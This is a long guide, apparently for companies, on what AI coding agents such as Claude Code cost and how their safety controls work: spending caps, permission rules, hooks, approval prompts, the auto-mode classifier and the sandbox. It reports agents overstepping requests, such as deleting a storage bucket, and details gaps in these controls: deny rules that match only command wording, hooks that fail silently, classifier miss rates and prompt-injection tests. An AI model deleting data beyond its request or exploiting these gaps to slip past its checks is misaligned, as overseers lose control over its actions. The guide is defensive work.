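### The price of one long session

Suppose a developer asks an agent to move an application to a new version of its web framework, and the agent finishes after 200 requests to the model. The first request contains 21,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and code. Each request then adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation: 400 written by the model and 600 of command output. The last request is 220,000 tokens long, and the 200 requests together contain 24.1 million input tokens.

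With caching, the provider stores each piece of text once and reads it back for every later request. In this simplified session all new text goes into the cache, so the ordinary input price never applies:

| | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 24.1 million tokens: $96.40 | None |
| Cache writes | None | 220,000 tokens: $1.10 |
| Cache reads | None | 23.88 million tokens: $4.78 |
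| Output | 80,000 tokens: $1.60 | 80,000 tokens: $1.60 |
| Total | $98.00 | $7.48 |

Caching matters less in short sessions. In Anthropic's example of a one-hour session with 50,000 input tokens on the older Opus 5, caching lowers the cost only from about 71 cents to 53.

Cached text also expires, by default after five minutes for developers who use an API key or a cloud provider. If the developer took a longer break before the last request, the provider would have to process all 220,000 tokens again, and the input for that request would cost $1.10 instead of about 5 cents.

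A cheaper model saves less than its list price suggests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $8 for input and $40 for output, twice the Opus 5.5 rates, while Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much as Opus 5.5. But all three charge the same $0.20 for cache reads, which make up most of the cost of a long session. If each model used the same number of tokens, the session would cost:

| Model | Without caching | With caching |
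|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | $49.00 | $6.13 |
| Opus 5.5 | $98.00 | $7.48 |
| Fable 5.2 | $196.00 | About $10.18 |

The last figure assumes that Fable 5.2's cache writes cost 1.25 times its input price, as on other Claude models. Moving from Opus to Sonnet would save only 18% with caching on. According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, the smallest model's prices rise fivefold for prompts over 100,000 tokens. This session would pass that length at its 81st request.

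Each subagent has its own conversation, which adds to the cost. Twenty subagents that each ran a session like this one on Opus 5.5 would cost about $150 instead of $7.48, and they could finish in the same amount of time as one agent. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 has coordinated more than a thousand subagents in testing. A thousand sessions at $7.48 each would cost about $7,500.

Dividing a fixed amount of work among subagents can lower the cost, however. If four subagents shared the 200 requests equally and each started with the same 21,000 tokens, they would cost $4.76 in total, because each conversation would be shorter. In practice, the total would be higher because subagents often read the same files, and the main agent has to brief them and read their summaries. Anthropic estimates that agent teams, which are groups of Claude Code instances working together, use about seven times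 as many tokens as a standard session when the members plan their work before changing anything.

### What developers spend

Anthropic publishes averages for Claude Code. The mid-2025 figures come from Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively*, and the newer ones from its current documentation:

| | Mid-2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average per developer | $6 a day | About $13 per active day |
| 90% of users stay below | $12 a day | $30 per active day |
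| Average per developer per month | About $50–60 | $150–250 |

The average monthly cost rose faster than the average daily cost. If the 2025 figure also counts only active days, the average developer went from about 8–10 active days a month to 12–19. The monthly cost would then have risen partly because developers used the agent on more days and partly because each active day cost more. Anthropic doesn't say how many companies the averages cover, and recommends that a company run a small pilot to find its own baseline.

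Uber is the best-documented case of a company exceeding its planned spending. Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported in June that Uber was limiting every employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool after exceeding its AI budget. An Uber spokesperson provided the figure. Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title, writes that Uber used up its budget for all of 2026 in four months. The cap is 6 to 10 times Anthropic's monthly average, so it probably restrains only the heaviest users.

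Bloomberg, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the change, also reported that Apple lowered the daily AI spending cap for some engineers from $300 to $200 in October and may go as low as $100 for some teams (republished by Deccan Chronicle as *Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending*, 2026). Slashdot's *Apple Is Putting Employees On an AI Budget* (2026) adds that Apple has capped some teams at $25.

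The original source for Citi is 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive*, which draws on leaks from Citi, Adobe, Atlassian, Amazon and other companies. Some companies cut off access to certain models, and Adobe was ending unlimited access to Claude. In at least one case, AI spending had tripled to more than $15 million a month.

The Information reported that AT&T had begun limiting some employees' access to Copilot and that Meta was limiting staff spending on Anthropic and other providers. It also cited a Bloomberg report of a similar cap at Walmart. In October, the consulting firm Accenture limited Claude spending to $29 a month after some employees had spent thousands of dollars (Hale, 2026, *Accenture employees will only be able to spend $29 on Claude*).

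These limits allow very different amounts of work. At the cached Opus 5.5 price of $7.48, they would cover roughly this many sessions like the one above:

| Company | Limit | Long sessions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | $1,500 per tool per month | 200 a month |
| Apple, some engineers | $200 a day | 27 a day |
| Accenture | $29 a month on Claude | Fewer than 4 a month |

Most of these reports rely on leaks or unnamed employees, so the exact amounts are less certain than Uber's.

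### Why forecasts failed

Willison finds Uber's overspending unsurprising because the company would have set its 2026 budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become.

Annual budgets also work poorly when spending grows fast. In ABC News' *AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026), Jue Wang of the consulting firm Bain says that token costs at many large clients have been doubling "almost every other month". If a company budgeted twelve times its January spending and spending then doubled every two months, it would use up its annual budget in early June. Wang's estimate is an impression rather than a measurement, but even much slower growth would push spending over a budget that assumed none.

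Vendors also changed how they charge. Until June 2026, GitHub sold Copilot with a monthly allowance of requests, and a quick question could cost the user as much as a coding session of several hours. GitHub (2026) announced that it had absorbed much of the rising cost and could not keep doing so. Since 1 June, Copilot has charged credits based on the number of tokens used and each model's price. An Enterprise seat still costs $39 a month and includes $39 of credits, enough for about five sessions like the one above. GitHub raised the included credits to $70 a month from June to August, so some customers would not have seen the full effect until September.

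Anthropic made a similar change. PYMNTS's *AI's Free Ride Is Over and the Tab Is Big* reports that Claude Enterprise customers now pay a flat $20 per user per month plus a usage charge. A company that had forecast its costs by multiplying seats by a fixed price now also had to predict how much its developers would use Claude.

Users can rarely estimate what even a single request will cost in a long conversation or a large project, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub Copilot customers suffer from sticker shock*. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agents call a model so often that company AI bills tripled while the price per token collapsed.

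### How a spending cap works

The Claude apps gateway, which a company hosts itself, is a detailed example of how spending caps work. Anthropic warns that without a limit for each developer, "one runaway agent fleet can spend the organization's entire commitment".

Suppose the company sets a default cap of $500 a month for everyone and a group cap of $100 a day for contractors. The group cap applies to each contractor separately, so ten contractors could spend $1,000 a day between them. For each period, the gateway applies the person's individual cap if there is one, then the lowest cap among their groups, and then the company default. If none of these is set, spending for that period is unlimited. A contractor here has both caps, and one who spends $100 every day will reach the monthly cap on the fifth day.

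When the contractor's agent calls the model, the gateway takes these steps:

1. It looks up the contractor's caps and spending so far in a database.
2. If the contractor has reached any cap, it refuses the request with error code 429. The message gives the date when the cap resets, and a marker tells the agent software not to retry.
3. Otherwise, it forwards the request to the model.
4. After the response, it counts the tokens, estimates the cost and adds it to the daily, weekly and monthly totals.

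Spending can exceed the cap because of the delay between steps 1 and 4. Suppose the contractor has spent $99.50 and 20 subagents each send a request at the same moment. The gateway checks every request against the same $99.50 total, which is below $100, so it forwards all 20. If each costs $0.85, the contractor ends the day at $99.50 + 20 × $0.85 = $116.50.

A cost of $0.85 per request is high but realistic. A request on Opus 5.5 would cost that much if it wrote 150,000 tokens to the cache after a break and produced 5,000 tokens of output. Late requests in the long session above cost about 6 cents each, and 20 of those would bring the total to about $100.60. The overshoot depends on the number of requests in progress and the price of each, so a thousand subagents each sending one $0.85 request could bring the total to $949.50. A company that expects at most 20 requests at $0.85 each to be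 in progress at once and cannot exceed $100 should set the cap at $83.

The gateway also lets a request through unchecked, and logs a warning, if the database does not answer within two seconds. A company can set the gateway to refuse these requests instead, but then a database failure stops every developer's agent. The default is reasonable for most companies if someone receives an alert when the warning appears. Otherwise, the caps could be off for hours without anyone noticing.

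Daily caps reset at midnight UTC, which is 4 p.m. in California in winter. A runaway agent that starts at 3 p.m. there could use up one day's cap before the reset and the next day's before the developer returns in the morning.

An administrator can quickly stop a developer's agents by setting the developer's cap to $0, which blocks further model requests until someone raises it. This works only if the agents use the gateway. It does not stop a command that is already running, so a deletion script the agent has started would continue.

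### Caps in other products

Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise consumption guide* describes monthly limits for the organisation, for groups and for individuals. A company can also give a group one shared budget, which suits a team with a fixed budget and uneven usage. A request in progress when a user reaches the limit still completes, so spending can go slightly over. Claude Tag, the Slack agent, bills its work in channels to the organisation, so user and group limits do not cap that work and it needs a separate limit.

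According to GitHub's *Budgets for usage-based billing*, Copilot first checks the user's own budget and always blocks the request if that budget has run out. It then draws on the company's shared pool of included credits. Once the pool is empty, each further credit costs one cent, and Copilot checks the budget for the user's cost centre (a unit to which the company assigns spending) or for the whole enterprise.

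Cost-centre and enterprise budgets do not stop usage by default, according to baeke.info (2026), a secondary source. An administrator has to turn on the option to stop usage separately for each budget, and until then the extra charges can grow without limit. A company that set a $5,000 budget and assumed it was a cap could therefore receive a bill for $20,000.

| | Claude apps gateway | Claude Enterprise | GitHub Copilot |
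|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Day, week or month | Month | Billing cycle |
| Which limit applies to a user | Individual, then lowest group cap, then company default | Individual, then group; administrators choose whether the higher or lower group limit applies | Individual, then cost centre's per-user budget, then universal |
| Shared group budget | No | Optional | Yes, for charges beyond the included credits |
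| Blocks further use | Yes | Yes | Always for user budgets; optional for the others |
| Alerts | Developer, at 75% and 95% | Administrators, at 75% and 90% of the organisation's limit | Administrators, as users approach their budgets |

GitHub's *Usage-based billing for organizations and enterprises* says Copilot no longer switches users to a cheaper model when they run out of requests. A developer who reaches the limit loses access to agents and chat but can still use simple code completion.

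Companies that use Codex or Cursor also need to find out whether each product's spending limit includes usage covered by the subscription, whether it blocks anything by default, and how far parallel requests can exceed it. They can test this on an account with a limit of a few dollars by starting several agents at once, waiting for the first refusal, and comparing the final charge with the limit.

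Each product's cap covers only its own usage. At Uber, spending on Claude Code does not reduce the allowance for Cursor, so a developer with both can spend $3,000 a month. None of these caps covers what an agent's commands cost elsewhere, such as the cost of cloud servers that it starts and leaves running. GitHub also bills separately for the computing time that Copilot uses to review code.

### Estimates and invoices

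The amounts on a developer's screen are estimates. Claude Code calculates a session's cost on the laptop from standard list prices, so it ignores the company's negotiated discount. The gateway also starts from list prices, although an administrator can enter different rates or multiply every amount by a fixed factor. If a company has a 20% discount but changes neither setting, the gateway would block a developer with a $100 cap after about $80 of real spending.

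The gateway can also undercount spending. When it does not recognise a model's name, it charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Fable 5.2's list price is higher, so a $100 cap would then allow $160 of real spending on that model, leaving caching aside. The gateway logs a warning when it uses this rate, and administrators should correct the price before relying on the cap.

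Only the provider's invoice shows what the company owes, but it may not show who spent the money. By default, all gateway users reach the provider through one shared credential, so the company needs the gateway's own records to divide the bill. Comparing the gateway's total with the invoice each month is a sensible check. A large difference could come from a discount, a wrong price, or agents that use the company's credential without going through the gateway.

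Claude Enterprise cost data usually arrives within about four hours but can take 24, and Anthropic may revise it until seven days after the end of the month. The data is suitable for budgeting but arrives too late to catch an agent while it is spending money. Claude Code's telemetry provides token counts and estimated costs for each user in near real time.

Some Claude seats include a usage allowance. Anthropic does not measure that usage in dollars, so an agent can run for hours within the allowance without appearing in the spend report.

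### Spending as a warning sign

Tracking spending is most useful for detecting many agents running at once. In the TraceLab sessions, one model call and the work around it took about half a minute on average. At that pace, the long session above would take a little over an hour and a half and cost less than $5 an hour. Twenty such agents together would reach a $100 cap in a little over an hour. A single agent stuck in a loop could run for many hours before reaching it.

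A fixed cap is therefore a poor way to notice a single runaway agent. The security team would do better to compare each person's spending with their own usual level and to look for spending without recent prompts from the developer. A developer who normally spends $10 a day and has spent $40 by noon may simply have a difficult task, and the team can ask them with a short message. Spending at 3 a.m. from someone who never works at night is more suspicious, and could also mean someone else is using their key.

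Many alarms will have harmless causes. Claude Code's scheduled tasks run even while a session is otherwise idle, and each run sends the full conversation. If a developer using an API key left the 220,000-token session open with a task running every ten minutes from 6 p.m. to 8 a.m., the cached text would expire before each run, and the night would cost more than $90. With text cached for an hour, the same work would cost a few dollars.

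Low spending does not show that an agent is safe. Ana Ruiz's agent deleted a storage bucket in a session that cost 21 cents, less than 2% of Anthropic's daily average. A spending cap that allowed normal work would not have stopped the deletion, nor would a cost alert have flagged it.

Caps can also cause damage. Anthropic notes that a task with several steps may pause partway when a user reaches the limit. If an agent deletes an old table and the gateway then refuses the request needed to load the replacement, the application may stay broken until someone raises the cap. Developers should not start a risky change to a live system when their budget is nearly spent, and an administrator should be available to raise the cap during such work.

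### Whether caps and rankings distort work

Before companies began to limit AI usage, some encouraged as much of it as possible. Meta held an internal competition that rewarded heavy use, and the Financial Times reported that Amazon had a leaderboard ranking employees by how much AI they used, which the company later scrapped. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, which profits when companies use more AI, said that an engineer earning $500,000 should be using $250,000 of tokens.

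Usage leaderboards reward consumption whether or not it produces anything, and the easiest way to climb one is to leave many agents running. An overseer should object for that reason alone, since nobody is watching the agents that run to improve someone's position. Willison calls Uber's cap a rational response and much more sensible than the leaderboards.

Caps distort work in the opposite direction. A developer near the limit may skip tests, avoid using an agent for a task it would do well, or switch to a personal account that the company cannot monitor. Switching accounts would be worse for the security team than a month of high spending. Willison estimates that two tools at Uber's limit would cost $36,000 a year, about 11% of a median Uber engineer's pay in the US. If an agent saves such an engineer more than about 11% of their time, a tighter cap could cost the company more than it saves.

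Spending caps also push people towards cheaper models. The effect on safety is hard to predict because, in experiments by Qu and colleagues, the rate of out-of-scope actions depended on the combination of model and agent software. A company that changes its default model to save money should first test the new one with its own agent software.

The evidence on either side is mostly anecdotes and executives' opinions, and none of these reports measures whether the quality of work changed after a company introduced a cap. Some token use is trivial. 404 Media's *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* describes leaked audio in which Accenture identifies converting PDFs into presentation slides as a large source of token use. This supports setting different limits for different jobs rather than one low limit for everyone.

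Anthropic advises companies to check how often people reach their limits and to find out why before raising them, since those people are often the most active adopters. This advice is sound, although Anthropic earns more when customers raise their limits. A developer who keeps reaching a limit may need more usage for valuable work or may have forgotten to stop an agent running in another window.

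## Restrictions inside the agent's own software

Claude Code can refuse a command, such as the bucket deletion in Ana Ruiz's session, before running it. The refusal can be based on permission rules, checks the company writes, the developer's answer to a prompt, or a second model's judgement. Claude Code can also run commands in a sandbox that limits which files and networks they can reach. Each control uses different information, so each misses different things.

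### Instructions and enforcement

Many teams write safety rules in CLAUDE.md, a file that Claude Code gives the model as standing instructions. The model can still break such rules and request a deletion, as the PocketOS agent did, but Claude Code blocks any call covered by a restriction that the software itself enforces.

Few written rules can be turned directly into enforced ones. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared security rules in CLAUDE.md files with Claude Code's built-in controls and found that, by its strict standard, only 4.4% had a matching control. An automatic count gave 16.6%, but it included any rule that mentioned a command, file or web domain that Claude Code could block, even if no setting could express the full condition. For example, "Never commit secrets" depends on a file's contents, which permission patterns don't inspect.

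A company should therefore go through its CLAUDE.md files and mark which security rules Claude Code can enforce. Another system can enforce some of the rest, for instance through a read-only database account. Any rule that still has no enforcement depends on the model following it.

Auto mode gives instructions somewhat more force. Its classifier reads CLAUDE.md and the developer's messages, and it treats "don't push" as a reason to block a push. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so a restriction can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and removes the message that stated it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must be guaranteed.

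### Permission rules

A permission rule matches a tool's name and usually part of its input, such as the text of a command, a file path or a web domain. Deny rules block a call, ask rules make Claude Code prompt the developer, and allow rules let the call run without a prompt. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. A more specific rule gets no priority, so an allow rule cannot make an exception to a deny rule.

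Ruiz's company could have used any of these rules:

| Rule | Listing buckets (`aws s3 ls`) | Deleting a bucket (`aws s3 rb`) |
|---|---|---|
| Deny `Bash(aws *)` | Refused | Refused |
| Allow `Bash(aws s3 *)` | Runs without a prompt | Runs without a prompt |
| Allow `Bash(aws s3 *)` and ask `Bash(aws s3 rb *)` | Runs without a prompt | Prompts Ruiz, even in auto mode |

The last combination is probably the best for daily work. The allow rule alone is risky because a call that matches it normally skips the classifier too, as may have happened in Ruiz's session. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow rules that would let the agent run almost any code, such as one covering every Python program, but keeps narrower ones.

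Deny rules apply in every permission mode, including bypass, but they only match the command as the model writes it. Anthropic says a rule covers the form Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". For example, a rule against `aws s3 rb` does not block a script that deletes buckets. Similarly, file rules cover Claude Code's own file tools and the file commands it recognises, but not a program that opens files itself.

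A rule in a settings file can block a whole MCP server or one of its tools, but not particular inputs to a tool. If a database server has a single tool for all queries, the company can block every query or none. To allow reads but block deletions, the company needs a hook or, better, a restricted database account.

Developers can add entries to managed allow and deny lists but can't remove any. They can therefore pre-approve commands that the company never considered, though not ones it has denied. The setting `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` makes Claude Code ignore all permission rules from developers and projects, including deny and ask rules, so Anthropic advises moving any of those that matter into the managed settings.

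Rules add no noticeable delay, but they waste developers' time when they are too broad. The rule in the first row of the table, for example, would be too broad for anyone who needs to list buckets.

### Hooks

A hook that runs before a tool call receives the tool's name and its full input. It can refuse the call, force a prompt, let the call skip the prompt, or make no decision. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives an example that blocks forced deletion of folders:

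1. The agent asks to run `rm -rf /tmp/build`.
2. Claude Code finds that the hook covers `rm` commands and passes the command to the company's script.
3. The script finds `rm -rf` in the text and returns a refusal with a reason.
4. Claude Code blocks the call and gives the model the reason.

For `rm file.txt`, the script would return no decision, and Claude Code would continue with its normal permission check. Claude Code runs these hooks before it evaluates the permission rules, but if either blocks a command, the other cannot allow it.

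This example searches the command for certain words, so it has the same weakness as a permission rule. A more useful hook for Ruiz's company would take the bucket's name from the command, look it up in a list of production buckets, and refuse the deletion if the name is there. The company could also write a hook that examines the queries an agent sends to a database server. Hooks apply to subagents too.

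A hook can fail without anyone noticing. Crosley warns in *Claude Code Hooks Explained* that exit code 1, which Unix programs usually return to report failure, does not block the agent's action. A script that blocks through its exit code has to return 2. Anthropic's example needs `jq`, a program for reading structured data. On a laptop without `jq`, the script would have no command text to search, so it would make no decision on any deletion. The security team should test each hook on a newly set-up laptop with a harmless command that the hook should block.

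Developers can't turn off hooks that come from managed settings, but the company also has to protect the script that each hook runs. If the script is in a project folder that developers and agents can edit, they can change what it checks. Each hook delays the call for as long as its script runs, so a slow lookup should run only for the commands that need it.

### Human approval

In Manual mode, the developer decides most calls that no rule or hook has settled. Claude Code shows the command with a short description and waits for a decision. The developer may know things that no rule contains, for example that the `shop-exports` bucket also holds last year's invoices.

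Approval fatigue, in which people get so many prompts that they stop reading them, may partly explain the 97% approval rate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%.

An experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 provides more direct evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

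Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked to 943. But the testers were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they had little to lose. A developer looking at a familiar production database might well be more careful.

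People do review some requests, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This suggests a company should reserve prompts for a few important actions, such as deleting storage, and allow routine commands through narrow rules. Claude Code's optional tracing feature records how long each call waited for a permission decision, so a team can check whether people answer even the important prompts within a second.

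Nobody can answer an approval prompt in a build pipeline. Recent versions of Claude Code start non-interactive runs in Manual mode unless someone sets another mode. They refuse any call that needs approval unless a rule, a hook or the program running the session grants it. The `dontAsk` mode also refuses anything that would cause a prompt. A job fails if the allow list is incomplete, but this is usually much less harmful than an unwanted deletion.

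Claude Code also prevents allow rules from approving `rm` commands that it recognises as deleting the home folder, the working folder or the root of the disk. In auto and bypass modes, a terminal session normally prompts the user about such a command and refuses it if nobody answers within two minutes. Anthropic warns that this check can miss some commands.

### Auto mode's classifier

In auto mode, Claude Code approves most file reads and edits in the working folder without sending them to the classifier. The classifier generally checks shell commands, web requests and calls to MCP servers, unless a rule has already decided them.

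Anthropic says the classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the call, the second reasons about it more carefully and makes the final decision.

The classifier receives the developer's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or, normally, the results of its calls. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. The classifier therefore lacks some context. If Ruiz's agent had listed the files in the bucket and found invoices, the classifier would still have no information about them.

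Mass deletion in cloud storage is on the default list of blocked actions. A developer can clear many of these blocks by approving the action, but must name both the action and what makes it dangerous. The instruction "Clear out the old exports" mentions neither the bucket nor its complete removal, so the classifier should have blocked the deletion if Claude Code had consulted it. A company can also define hard denials, which a developer's approval cannot override in auto mode.

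Claude Code refuses a call when the classifier gives no verdict, for instance because the check timed out or the reply was unreadable. This is the safe choice for a deletion, but a classifier outage can stop agents from working. Companies that use their own gateway should test it with auto mode, because a gateway that cuts off or rewrites responses can remove the verdicts.

After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the developer. If nobody is there to prompt, it refuses the call and lets the agent continue with other work. Claude Code won't end the run, so 20 refusals in an unattended job are a reason for someone to check it.

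The classifier also checks a subagent's task before the subagent starts, then checks each of its actions the same way it checks the main agent's. It reviews the subagent's finished work as well, but can only attach a warning because the actions have already happened.

Each separate classifier request adds a delay, and on Enterprise plans and cloud providers it also counts towards token usage. When Anthropic's or the cloud provider's servers run the check as part of the main model request, there is no separate request to count.

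### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic's first figures came from a version of the classifier that ran on Sonnet 4.6. The August article added the comparison with human testers and a test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. An outside stress test, which besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises, produced much worse results:

| Test | Size | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
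|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond the request | 52 | 17% | Not measured |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Commands also shown to human testers | 1,053 | 11% | Not measured |
| Apollo's invented attacks, after improvements | Not given | 7% | Not measured |
| Outside stress test | 253 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

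The 17% is the most relevant of Anthropic's figures, because these were real cases in which an agent overstepped while trying to help. But it is based on only 52 actions, about nine of which were missed, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A user who asks to "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to overwriting the repository's history. Ruiz's request to clear out old exports is vague in the same way.

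Anthropic could have reduced misses by accepting more interruptions. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the 52 actions but wrongly blocked about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary calls (8.5%). Adding the second stage reduced the wrong blocks to about 40 but raised the misses to 17%.

The outside test used four kinds of operations work: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and cleaning up build files. The researchers varied how precisely each request named its target, how much an action could affect, and how risky the environment was. Claude Opus judged the resulting actions, and people checked its judgements.

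Of the 253 actions, 160 reached the classifier, and it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones among them. The rates on besthub.dev imply that it missed 64 dangerous actions and that another 51 never reached it. A more accurate classifier would not have stopped those 51, which were probably mostly file edits in the working folder that Claude Code approves automatically.

These results are compatible because the tests used different actions. The classifier seems to catch most plainly dangerous commands, but it is much less reliable when someone gives a vague instruction about shared systems. The outside test also used Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, and Anthropic has since improved the classifier. In Apollo's test, the changes reduced the miss rate from 12% to 7%, and on attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed.

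Evidence from real use weakly favours auto mode. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions, counting harm as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. A model graded the sessions, and people may choose different modes for different work, so the mode may not explain the whole gap. The sample contained only flagged sessions, so the percentages don't measure how common such harm is overall.

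Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The tester study shows that another prompt in a long series is not enough for this review.

### The sandbox

A sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files a command can change and which network addresses it can contact, however the command is worded. The limits also cover any program the command starts, including a script whose contents no permission rule has checked.

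According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a sandboxed command can by default read most of the computer but write only to the working folder. Its network traffic goes through a local proxy that permits only approved domains. The proxy also blocks command-line downloads from unapproved domains, which would remain possible if a company blocked only Claude Code's web-fetching tool.

Three of the defaults are too permissive for a company that relies on the sandbox:

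| Default | Stricter setting |
|---|---|
| If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it | `sandbox.failIfUnavailable: true` |
| If a command fails in the sandbox, the agent can request to run it outside, subject to the normal permission check | `sandbox.allowUnsandboxedCommands: false` |
| If a command needs a new domain, Claude Code can ask the developer | `sandbox.network.allowManagedDomainsOnly: true` |

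Anthropic notes that Claude Code's built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside the sandbox. If a company runs all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine, its limits apply to those too.

The sandbox doesn't block harmful actions within its limits. An agent can still delete the working folder, including changes that the developer hasn't saved elsewhere. The proxy filters by domain name and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so if the company approves Amazon's storage service to let agents list buckets, the proxy also lets through requests to delete them. Only Amazon's own permissions can allow listing while blocking deletion.

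Developers get fewer prompts with the sandbox on, because Claude Code can run most sandboxed commands without asking. But someone has to maintain the list of domains, and some tools, including Docker, don't work inside the sandbox. According to the May 2026 documentation, the sandbox supported macOS, Linux and WSL 2 but not native Windows, so a company with Windows laptops should check whether that has changed before making the sandbox mandatory.

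In Anthropic's cloud sessions, a separate proxy handles git traffic. Anthropic says the proxy checks the branch and the destination repository before allowing a push. A list of approved domains couldn't distinguish between branches or repositories on the same domain.

### Codex, Copilot and Cursor

The August article includes one direct comparison with Codex, which Anthropic commissioned from a company called Trajectory Labs. It tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. There were 72 scenarios, and each ran ten times:

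| Product and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code, bypass mode | 0.09% |
| Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | 19.03% |

Codex's Auto-review stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that succeeded without it. Claude Code's attack success rate was close to zero even without the classifier, so most of the difference between the products must come from something else, probably the models. The test used July versions, and OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The test also measured resistance to attackers, which is weak evidence of how often an agent misreads an ordinary request.

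The comparison didn't include Copilot or Cursor. A company can extend the test-bucket trial to all of these products by adding a rule against the deletion and checking whether each product refuses. The company should also find out what happens when a custom check crashes, when the automatic reviewer is unavailable, and when the product can't start its sandbox. Copilot's cloud agent needs its own test, because restrictions on the developer's laptop don't affect it.

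### Delivering the policy

Claude Code can receive managed settings from four kinds of source. In order of priority, they are:

| Source | Label in `/status` | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's servers or the company's gateway | `remote` | The company's administrators |
| Operating-system policy, usually from device management | `plist` or `HKLM` | An administrator of the machine |
| Managed settings file | `file` | An administrator of the machine, if the company protects the file |
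| Windows user registry | `HKCU` | The developer |

By default, Claude Code takes most settings from the highest-priority source that contains any policy and ignores the others. Suppose a company has put 40 deny rules in a file on every laptop, and someone later turns on telemetry through Anthropic's admin console. The console outranks the file, so Claude Code then ignores all 40 rules without warning. The company can avoid this by keeping the whole policy in the highest-priority source or by setting `managedSourcesBehavior` to `merge` in that source.

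Settings from Anthropic's servers refresh hourly. If a session checked for updates at 14:00 and an administrator adds a deny rule at 14:05, the rule may not reach that session until 15:00. New hooks can take longer, because an interactive session applies them only after the developer accepts a dialog. In an emergency, withdrawing the agent's credential is faster.

A new machine can also start its first session before the settings arrive. If the download fails, Claude Code uses the last copy it received, or runs without these settings if it has never received one. A company can turn on `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` to make Claude Code exit instead. It should set this on the device so that it applies to the first launch. With this setting on, developers can't start Claude Code while Anthropic's servers are unreachable.

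Sessions that run through Bedrock or its Google and Microsoft equivalents don't fetch settings from Anthropic's servers, so they need a gateway or settings on the device. Anthropic-hosted cloud sessions don't read a laptop's settings, so they need server-managed settings. Anthropic describes server-managed settings as "a client-side control, not a security boundary" and recommends putting settings on managed devices when a company needs stronger enforcement.

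### Checking each machine

An administrator can confirm the policy on a machine in four steps:

1. Run `/status` in Claude Code and find the "Setting sources" line. It should list "Enterprise managed settings" with the expected label from the table above. If the line is missing, no managed policy is in force.
2. Look for a "Skipped sources" line, which lists any policy that reached the machine but that Claude Code is not using.
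3. Run `claude doctor`, which reports invalid settings and whether the download from Anthropic's servers succeeded.
4. Run `/permissions` to see the rules in effect and the file each one came from. Then ask the agent to run a harmless command that the policy denies, and confirm that Claude Code refuses it.

The third step matters because errors have very different effects. If one deny rule is invalid, Claude Code skips it with a warning and applies the rest, so the command it was meant to block may still run. If Claude Code can't read the deny list at all, it doesn't apply the allow rules in the same policy until someone fixes the list. If the settings file isn't valid JSON, Claude Code won't start.

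A policy file with the wrong access rights is more dangerous than a damaged one because, according to Anthropic, sessions start without the file's policy when the developer's account can't read it. An administrator testing from an account with full rights would not notice the problem, so the test should run under an ordinary developer's account.

Each check covers only the environment where it was run, so a Windows laptop with WSL 2 needs one check in Windows and another inside WSL. To check many laptops, the device management system could run `claude doctor` under each developer's account and collect the output, after a trial on a few machines. It should repeat this after every policy change and major update. Sessions that were open during the change need a separate check, because a minimum-version setting stops an outdated copy of Claude Code from starting but doesn't end one that is already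 running.

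## Restrictions in the systems the agent can change

Removing the permission to delete storage buckets from Ana Ruiz's Amazon credential stops a script from deleting one, whereas denying `aws s3 rb` in Claude Code does not. Amazon checks the credential's permissions on every request and refuses any request they don't allow, however the command is worded and whether an agent, a script or Ruiz sent it.

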